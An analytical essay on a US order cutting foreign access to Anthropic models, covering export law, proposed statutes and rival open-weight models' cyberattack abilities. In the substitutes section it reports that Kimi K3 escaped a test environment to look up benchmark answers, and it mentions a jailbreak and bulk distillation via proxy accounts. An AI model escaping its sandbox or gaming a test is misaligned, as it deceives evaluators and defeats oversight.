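Many European politicians took the June order as proof that they needed their own AI. In France, Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella on the right urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left talked of "a digital colony of the U.S." Kanishka Narayan, the British minister responsible for AI, said the model had been cut off by "a decision taken in another country", according to The Spectator Australia's *America’s Anthropic blackout won’t make the world safer* (2026). A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the U.S. government had shown it could use access to AI as leverage in foreign policy.

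Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks this reading is wrong. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the administration wanted the models offline for everyone, since by press accounts it first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily, which would have cut off Americans too. To order them offline, officials needed a legal tool they could use that day, and he finds only one obvious candidate, export control, which works by restricting foreigners. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly directs what companies make, and no American agency can recall an AI model as it can a medicine. On this account, the order singled out foreigners because of the law officials used, and they had no particular wish to hurt Europe.

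Christakis is persuasive that the 12 June cutoff was not an attack on France, since American users lost Fable 5 at the same moment as French ones. His argument explains less of what happened two weeks later, when Lutnick restored Mythos 5 only to American institutions. By then officials had had time to choose, and they put Americans first. That doesn't show hostility to Europe, because a government may find it easier to vet domestic companies.

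He also accepts much of his opponents' case, agreeing that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, that Washington should have notified its allies, and that Europe's dependence is real. But he disputes that Europe is better off without such models, arguing that European banks and hospitals need them to find flaws before attackers do.

What Europe should do about the order depends partly on whether Washington meant to cut it off. If the cut-off was a side effect of a badly chosen law, Congress could write a better one, or Washington could agree to warn its allies. Either would be far cheaper than building a European rival to Anthropic. But if officials might cut off Europe on purpose, say during a trade dispute, a promise of notice would be worth little. Nobody has shown that they have done so yet, but a careful government would still want some protection, because it can't know who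 will be commerce secretary in five years.

### What governments have committed

Europe's push for sovereign AI began before the order. The European Commission had announced a technological sovereignty package earlier in June, including proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies and reduce reliance on American ones. Chan (2026) reports in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Canada announced a plan at about the same time to help "middle powers" develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The order gave both governments an example to cite. Carney said the order showed the need to "build out and diversify".

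The largest European sum dates from February 2025, when the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The fund is about a third of what Anthropic alone must pay for computing in the twelve months after September 2026. The laws in the June package could matter more for procurement. If they steered ministries towards European suppliers, Mistral would have a steady income without having to compete with OpenAI for it. The Commission's spokesman has said that its measures should not discriminate against partners, which may limit how far it can favour European suppliers. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes another response, a plan the Commission put forward on 7 July.

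In Britain, advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely successor to Prime Minister Keir Starmer, were working by early July on a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies. Kahn doubted that Britain could become a leader in AI without them. In December the government's plans included £146.8 million for British AI chips, about what Anthropic's computing contracts cost per day. The comparison is a little unfair, since a grant can help start a chip company without funding everything it later builds, but it suggests how far Britain is from competing at the frontier. British ministers have continued to work with the American companies. They ruled out a new AI law for now, and Burnham spoke to Altman about international safeguards.

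### What a country must own to be safe from a cut-off

Suppose a health ministry uses a model to sort referral letters from family doctors. If it buys hosted access from an American company, a US government order can stop the service the same evening, as happened with Fable 5. To avoid that risk, the ministry needs its own copy of the weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model or one from a domestic developer such as Mistral.

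The ministry also needs somewhere to run the models. A data centre in Frankfurt does not help much if an American cloud company owns it, because the US government can give orders to that company. The ministry or a local firm has to own the machines or rent them from someone outside US control. The ministry also needs engineers who can keep the system running, repair its safeguards and notice when it starts making mistakes. These engineers have to be available during a crisis, so a support contract with a firm in California is not enough.

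The chips will almost certainly be foreign. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. But chips are much harder to cut off than a service, because those already installed keep working after an export ban. The ban has an effect only when the chips wear out or the country needs more. It might therefore take several years to stop the hospital's letters, which the loss of a foreign service would have stopped overnight.

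So a medium-sized country can probably afford to protect the services it already runs. Keeping up with the frontier is far harder because it takes a new model every few months, tens of thousands of new chips a year, and researchers whom American companies are also trying to hire. Even the United States depends on other countries for this. Taiwanese factories make most of the best chips for American designers, using machines from the Netherlands. Mensch argued at Evian that such mutual dependence keeps the global economy stable. It gives Europe some bargaining power, though withholding chip-making machines would hurt European companies as well as American ones.

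Canada's idea of pooling resources makes sense if each member gets its own copy of the model and has its own machines to run it on. Ten countries could split the cost of training a model that none could afford alone. But if only one of them held the weights, the other nine would depend on that country instead of on the United States.

For now, the best models governments can download come from China. Kahn notes that they can be used without sending data to China, but that some people expect the US government to stop American firms from using them. A European bank with a branch in New York might then have to drop its Chinese fallback because of another American rule.

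### China's control over its own developers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to China, so Chinese officials had little to lose from the June order. They have more reason to worry about losing the companies and people that make Chinese AI competitive. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models.

China has used export law to influence foreign deals. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the most valuable part of the app. In January 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, complied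 with Chinese rules on exports and investment. A Chinese founder who wants to sell to an American buyer therefore can't count on escaping those rules by moving the company abroad.

Chinese officials also try to keep experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that the travellers would reveal confidential information. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow content rules, and many need a security assessment before launch. Services that aren't available to that public are exempt. But the clearance that DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly got in October 2026 implies that developers now need some kind of approval to take their models overseas too.

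At the same time, Chinese developers give weights away to anyone who wants them, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July. This is mostly compatible with the government stopping AI researchers from travelling abroad. The weights let a foreigner run the model, but they don't reveal how the team chose its training data, which experiments failed or what it plans to do next. China keeps the people who know these things, while foreign companies get used to building on Chinese models. Open weights also suit a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users supply the computing.

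The policies will conflict more as open models become more dangerous. A model that can break into an American bank can probably break into a Chinese one too. In July Kahn thought that within months some open model could probably turn software flaws into working attacks, as Mythos can. Chinese officials would then have the same reasons as Lutnick to restrict a model, but they would have to act before the developer published the weights. A developer that gives away its best model also has less to sell, and its investors may eventually want it to stop.

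For a foreign government, this makes Chinese models more secure than American ones in one way and less secure in another. A ministry can keep the version of Kimi K3 it has downloaded, but it has no assurance that Moonshot will publish the next one, and a model that nobody updates will gradually become a poor defence against attackers who have newer ones.

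## Whether export law covers a foreign user's prompt

Suppose a lawyer in Berlin pastes a contract into Fable 5 and asks for a summary. Her prompt goes to a server in Virginia, where the model runs, and the summary is sent back to her. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before allowing this. He relied on export law, so the order was valid only if something in the exchange counts as an export. The export could be the model's weights, her access to the running model, or the answer she receives.

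### The two provisions in the letter

News Times quotes the operative sentence, which required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The lawyer in Berlin falls under the rule on sending items abroad, while a German student in Boston who asks the same question falls under the deemed-export rule, which covers releases to foreigners inside the United States.

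Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a section of the Export Administration Regulations that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will get the item. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a finding of such risk some factual basis. But Germany is not one of those countries, and a lawyer checking a contract is not a military-intelligence user. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground "without precedent". Earlier "is informed" letters about chips concerned specific buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

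The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence unit can hire a front company in Berlin, and that Anthropic would see only a German customer. This risk is real, but it applies to almost anything sold online. If this risk justified a worldwide ban, the list of countries in section 744.22 would hardly matter.

Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision suits a new AI model better because it does not depend on military-intelligence users. But the same section sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying such technologies. In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process before naming the two models and, if not, what allowed the department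 to skip it. Officials could reasonably answer that an interim power is of little use in an emergency if they must first invite public comment.

Even if both provisions apply, they only let the government restrict exports. It still has to show that Anthropic exported something to Berlin.

### The weights

Sending a copy of Fable 5's weights to Berlin would be the clearest case of an export. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". But the weights stay in Virginia when the lawyer uses the model, so a control on exporting them would not affect her.

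An export control on model weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States who work with the weights directly. Giving someone access to weights is probably a "release" under export law, according to the Harvard Law Review. Rozenshtein warns that in the long run such a control would make it much harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

The letter named the models without singling out their weights. Mayer Brown writes that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. In the 2018 act, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996.

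### Access to the running model

For years BIS told companies that remote use was not an export. In 2009 it concluded that providing computing power through a cloud service fell outside the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS treated software the same way. A company could let foreigners use a program hosted on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The Berlin lawyer's use of Fable 5 seems to meet these conditions, unless the answer is controlled technology.

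Whether the rule covers the student in Boston depends on whether Anthropic "released" the model to him. BIS said in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The student sees only the model's answer. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, so a company can give the student a complete working program without making a deemed export, and it would be strange if letting him type questions into a program on someone else's server counted as a deemed export.

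The government's best reply is that a model's answers in effect carry its technology abroad, because they can be used to train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by repeatedly warning that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. That comparison helps the student more than the lawyer in Berlin, since sending object code there would be an export.

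Distillation is also a poor argument against the lawyer's access because it takes a very large number of answers, and a summary of one contract teaches a rival almost nothing. The argument might support limits on bulk use by accounts linked to AI laboratories, but it cannot justify requiring a licence for every foreign user.

Anthropic could also have pointed to section 734.7, the exception for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it looks weak for Fable 5. Anyone could pay to use the model, but Anthropic did not release copies, and Mythos 5 was not even on general sale. The exception fits open-weight models much better.

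BIS has since regulated one kind of remote access without claiming that remote access is an export. Its November rule on overseas data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies requires a licence for the chips, which physically leave the country. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule is only modest evidence about AI models because it deals with hardware.

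If access were an export, Anthropic's customers would also have to worry about export law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check any internal tool that could send a foreign employee's request to either model. A bank in Chicago, for example, might break the rules if its coding software automatically sent Fable 5 a request from an employee in Frankfurt.

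### The answer as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that some answers sent to a user in Berlin could be exports because "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use items the export regulations already control, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If the user asked for the missing part of a controlled hacking tool and the model supplied it, sending the answer might be an export in the same way as emailing her the instructions.

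This is probably the government's strongest theory, because it matches what officials feared and something clearly crossed the border. But it covers only some answers, and would not cover a contract summary, for example. To block every answer, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. That leads back to the dispute over how serious the Amazon jailbreak was.

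Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build. BIS has said that potential access is not a release, and answers the model has not yet given are only potential access. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive abilities without claiming power over AI models in general. That reading would make the order easier to defend, but Lutnick's wording was much broader.

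### Why sanctions law fits no better

The Treasury runs American sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which in some respects reaches further than export control. The sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the law to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

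Harvard Law Review also considers an existing emergency order on threats to American information technology. That order was meant for imports, and it requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries. They would have trouble classifying a Berlin lawyer as one. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Commerce could argue that if sanctions can cover cloud services, export controls can too, but the two powers come from different statutes.

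### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, tried to have a court settle the question by suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcing it.

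Legion argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It said neither the 2018 act nor IEEPA authorized the order, and that Fable 5's answers were informational materials. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) treats the major questions argument as the most consequential claim, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision against Trump's emergency tariffs.

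The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so the dispute could recur, and a short order could again end before a judge rules on it.

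### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Supporters of the bill still took this view after the June order. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement dated 25 June, called remote access a "dangerous loophole" that the bill would close.

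The bill weakens the government's argument, because there would be little need for it if Commerce already had the power. But a government lawyer could reply that Congress was only making an existing power explicit. Most of the debate was also about Chinese companies renting American chips, though one supporter mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is more similar to access to Mythos.

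The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The commerce secretary must also decide that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. If Lutnick decided this about Fable 5, the bill would probably cover both the lawyer in Berlin and the student in Boston. A cosponsor told the House that the bill was aimed at people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text the House passed does not limit it to those countries.

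The bill adds remote access to ten sections of the 2018 act. Section 4817, which Lutnick cited in June, is not among them, so he might have to use one of the act's other powers to issue a similar order. He would also have to keep congressional committees informed about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the legislation tracker The Lobby lists the Senate's vote as pending.

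### The case for a new statute

Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory plausible but thinks Congress should write the rules anyway. He argues that the government needs meaningful standards and a defined process if it is going to switch frontier models on and off for security reasons. Even if a court upheld the June order, Anthropic might still not know how to avoid another one for its next model.

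The Center for American Progress puts more weight on the danger of abuse. It worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. It calls for disclosure and court review whichever law officials use, so that they cannot avoid these safeguards by choosing a different statute.

Rasser separates who judges a model from what the government may do about it. He proposes a narrow emergency power and an independent agency built around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Developers would submit models for a 30-day review before release. If a serious threat were reported later, the agency would have 72 hours to verify it before imposing a temporary order. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, while an acute national security threat could justify an emergency order.

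Rasser would have CAISI check a specific claim against tests it had already done. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, so doing this in 72 hours seems feasible with enough staff. It currently has only about 30 people, and Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped version would cost $84 million a year.

Two of the four members of Congress who signed the June letter to Lutnick have since introduced bills. Jay Obernolte is the lead sponsor of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Ted Lieu is the lead sponsor of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Neither bill is mainly about foreigners. The table compares the two bills with Rasser's emergency power and the Remote Access Security Act.

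| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Standard of proof | Time limit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use that could pose a serious risk to security or foreign policy | The commerce secretary's own determination | None in the bill | The bill adds none |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination at first; a final order needs written findings, and at a hearing the secretary must show adequate evidence | 45 days, then 90-day orders that the secretary can renew | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims |
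| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" that has already happened | The homeland security secretary's determination, after consulting other officials | None in the bill | A federal appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
| Rasser | A credible, acute threat | An independently validated finding, with the burden on the government | A written decision within 30 days, or the order lapses | Yes |

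The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute, for example, by providing help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available" elsewhere. Anthropic could have cited its tests showing that other public models found the same flaws. But the bill's separate exception for public information excludes information from other AI models, so the two sides could still have disagreed about whether the help was publicly available.

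Under this bill, even a first, provisional order would have to include an explanation of the risk and the conditions for ending the restriction. Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless he found in writing that there was no time. But courts generally could not review the order during its first 45 days. Fable 5 was offline for less than half that time, so on timing alone, the whole June shutdown could have happened without judicial review.

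The bill would also let the secretary restrict a model for "categories of persons", which could presumably mean foreigners. It would be the only legal way for officials to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, Lutnick might argue that he could still use export law if he gave diversion to Chinese military intelligence as his reason.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the June order. A covered incident includes a model resisting a shutdown, escaping control, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing. The bill is better suited to stopping a model that has gone out of control than to deciding which foreigners may use one. Once the secretary issues an order, the company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration.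 The order stays in force while the request is pending, and the request fails if the secretary does not answer within five days.

### Would a statute entrench licensing?

The main objection to these proposals is that they could make an emergency measure routine. Officials who restrict a model now have to rely on doubtful law, which may make them hesitate. A statute would remove much of that doubt. An agency with staff and a budget would also have reason to keep finding models to review, and the commerce secretary could renew a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act repeatedly.

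The objection is strongest against Rasser's 30-day review, which would apply to models that nobody has shown to be dangerous. He replies that most of the review could happen alongside the tests developers already run, and that companies can plan for a known delay much more easily than for a sudden shutdown. He also thinks a respected American review could help companies sell abroad, as a common security standard helped cloud providers sell to the US government. That may be true for some buyers, but foreign governments would still have to trust an American agency.

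The doubtful legal basis for Lutnick's order did little to restrain him in June. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and complied within five hours, long before any court could have ruled. A narrow emergency power with a deadline would protect a company in that position better than current law does, especially if a court could review the order in its first few days. Rasser would have his proposed agency expire unless Congress votes to renew it, so that it doesn't become permanent by default.

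## Whether excluded users find substitutes

A bank in Jakarta that a US order cuts off from Claude may be able to move to a comparable model within a week. In that case, the order has denied the bank almost nothing and Anthropic has lost a customer. If no comparable model exists, the bank has to do without, but it will probably return when the order ends, so Anthropic loses only a few weeks of fees.

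An official who thinks American models have no equal can therefore argue that a restriction works and costs little, while a company that thinks good substitutes exist can argue that it is useless and expensive. Both positions are coherent, but neither side has been consistent. In June Anthropic played down abilities it had been advertising, and the Commerce Department cut off foreign users while promoting American AI to them.

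Whether excluded users can find an adequate substitute depends on the task. A model that is good enough for checking loan documents may be useless for breaking into a web browser.

If the best substitute is five months behind, defenders get a useful head start on repairs. But five months hardly matter to a ministry choosing a supplier for the next ten years, because the substitute may match today's best model before the ministry has finished installing it. A customer that leaves because of an order that lasts only three weeks may also stay away for years.

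### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos?

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, opened its model GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, and published the weights three days later. According to Kahn, the Wall Street Journal had reported by early July that a security firm considered the model equal to Mythos.

The security company Semgrep made a similar comparison in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026). It asked models to find one type of flaw, in which a website shows a person's record to any user who changes the ID number in a request. It scored them on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus.

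Despite the title, Semgrep did not test Mythos. It also warned that its results came from one task, one dataset and one run. An older Claude model beat its successors, which suggests that chance played some part. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites this test and one by another security firm, Graphistry, as evidence that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

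Semgrep's results on tooling may matter more to an excluded user. Opus 4.8 scored 53% inside the company's own system, which lists the places where a flaw could be and points the model at them. A foreign security team with good tools and a weaker model might therefore do better than one that only prompts a stronger model. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports a similar result for a small Chinese model running on a laptop. With the right tools, the model produced about as many findings on two apps as much larger models did, though the findings may not have been equally good.

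But Kahn points out that other public models could also spot many of the flaws that Mythos found. Mythos stood out because it could combine flaws into a working attack without human help. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Commerce Department's CAISI, measured something much closer to that ability. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

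| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

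GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview at building attacks. Their scores on science questions were nearly equal, but every model scores above 90% on those questions, so those scores are of little use for comparing them. The claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos seems roughly right about finding certain flaws but wrong about exploiting them.

CAISI is part of the department that issued the June order, and a large gap supports that department's case. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and placed the model at a similar level.

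The table also shows that some users lost little in June. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale abroad while the order was in force. A German company that had used Fable 5 to look for flaws in its own software could use Opus 4.8 directly, which had already been answering most of those requests, or use GPT-5.5. For many foreign users, the best substitute was therefore another American model. The Glasswing partners who lost Mythos 5 had no comparable substitute.

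### How many months behind the open models are

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in months, because defenders can't tell from a difference in test scores how long they have to prepare. It finds closed models that perform similarly to an open-weight model and counts the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

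The estimate is a range because AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI warned that these results could not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

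At first it looked as if excluded users might not find substitutes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI and CAISI tested it together. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

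In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 with much better results. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Zhipu also said the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. However, SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Semgrep's follow-up, *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, placed it level with Opus 4.8 and behind the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

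Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The model solved 81% of tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, up from 33.3% for K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data, but this made only a modest difference, since a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says that it did not set out to teach the model to hack, and that the ability came from security content scattered through its general training data and security tasks mixed into its later training. If that's right, other developers' models will probably gain the same ability whether or not the developers want it.

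AISI has now run its own tests of K3.1 Pro, which is useful because a developer's own scores deserve some suspicion. In August, Kimi K3 was caught escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

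Anthropic released Mythos 5, one of America's most tightly restricted models, on 9 June. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of an equivalent model, K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, about five months later. Anthropic now has stronger models, and AISI thinks the gap has broadly held. A Mozilla report in September put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

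This evidence gives some support to the government's argument about time. In June an attacker without access to Mythos 5 could not download a model as good, and five months is enough to repair a lot of software. But the order also kept Mythos 5 from foreign defenders for at least 18 of the roughly 148 days they had before the open model was due.

The evidence also suggests that a control on any one model should expire. Suppose Lutnick had kept Mythos 5 away from foreigners until Christmas. From November, a criminal in Minsk could have downloaded Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about as good at attacking networks and refused no requests. A hospital in Lyon still could not have bought Mythos 5. It could have downloaded Kimi K3 too, but that model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and running it takes far more computing power than most hospitals own.

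### Substitutes for ordinary work

Most of Anthropic's foreign customers have no interest in attacking browsers. A lawyer in Berlin who wants a good summary of a contract has a much better choice of substitutes than someone who wants to attack a browser.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives scores from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that rates models on making spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Fable 5 scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. These are Elo ratings, so the gap between two scores predicts how often a judge would prefer one model's work to the other's. Under the standard formula, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 in about 86% of direct comparisons, and Opus 4.8 would beat it in about 63%.

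A customer who moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 in June would therefore have noticed the difference, but one who moved from Opus 4.8 might not have minded much, especially at a lower price. Better alternatives soon appeared. In July, the German broadcaster DW reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key general benchmarks, although the American and British testers found that month that K3 was far behind on exploits. By October, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Maier warns that Moonshot assembled its comparisons from several sources and that they are not like for like.

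A limit on foreigners can therefore keep the most dangerous abilities, which few customers use, out of their hands for a few months. But it also excludes the many customers who want help with contracts and spreadsheets and can get most of it elsewhere. Officials could get the same security with fewer lost sales by restricting only the dangerous abilities, roughly as Anthropic did by selling Fable 5 widely and Mythos 5 to a few customers.

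A Chinese model can be a hard choice even when it scores well. A bank may worry about its reputation, and if it rents the model from an American host such as Fireworks, the Commerce Department can still give that host orders. But after June, some customers may care more about having a model that nobody can withdraw than about a few points on a benchmark.

### How much the substitutes owe to distillation

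Foreign customers of an American model may also be using it to build a substitute. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model made by Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. A busy corporate customer might well generate 5,000 answers in a day, so a provider looking only for unusually heavy use could miss a project like this.

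Distillation can pass on selected skills, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

American officials describe efforts much larger than a university project. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that rivals used to avoid detection while extracting abilities from American models, according to the security association ASIS. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported.

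At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a way for Washington to prepare controls on models and algorithms. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' output to train competing models.

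Sources disagree on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have an interest in the answer they gave, and none estimated the effect in months or test scores.

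The Trump administration has claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. But Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June before the order and came back on 1 July, and Moonshot was showing K3 at a conference in Shanghai by 17 July. That gave Moonshot less than three weeks of access in total. It could have collected many answers from Fable 5 and used them in the last stage of training, but they can hardly account for most of what K3 can do. Earlier Claude models, which were available for much longer, would be a more likely source.

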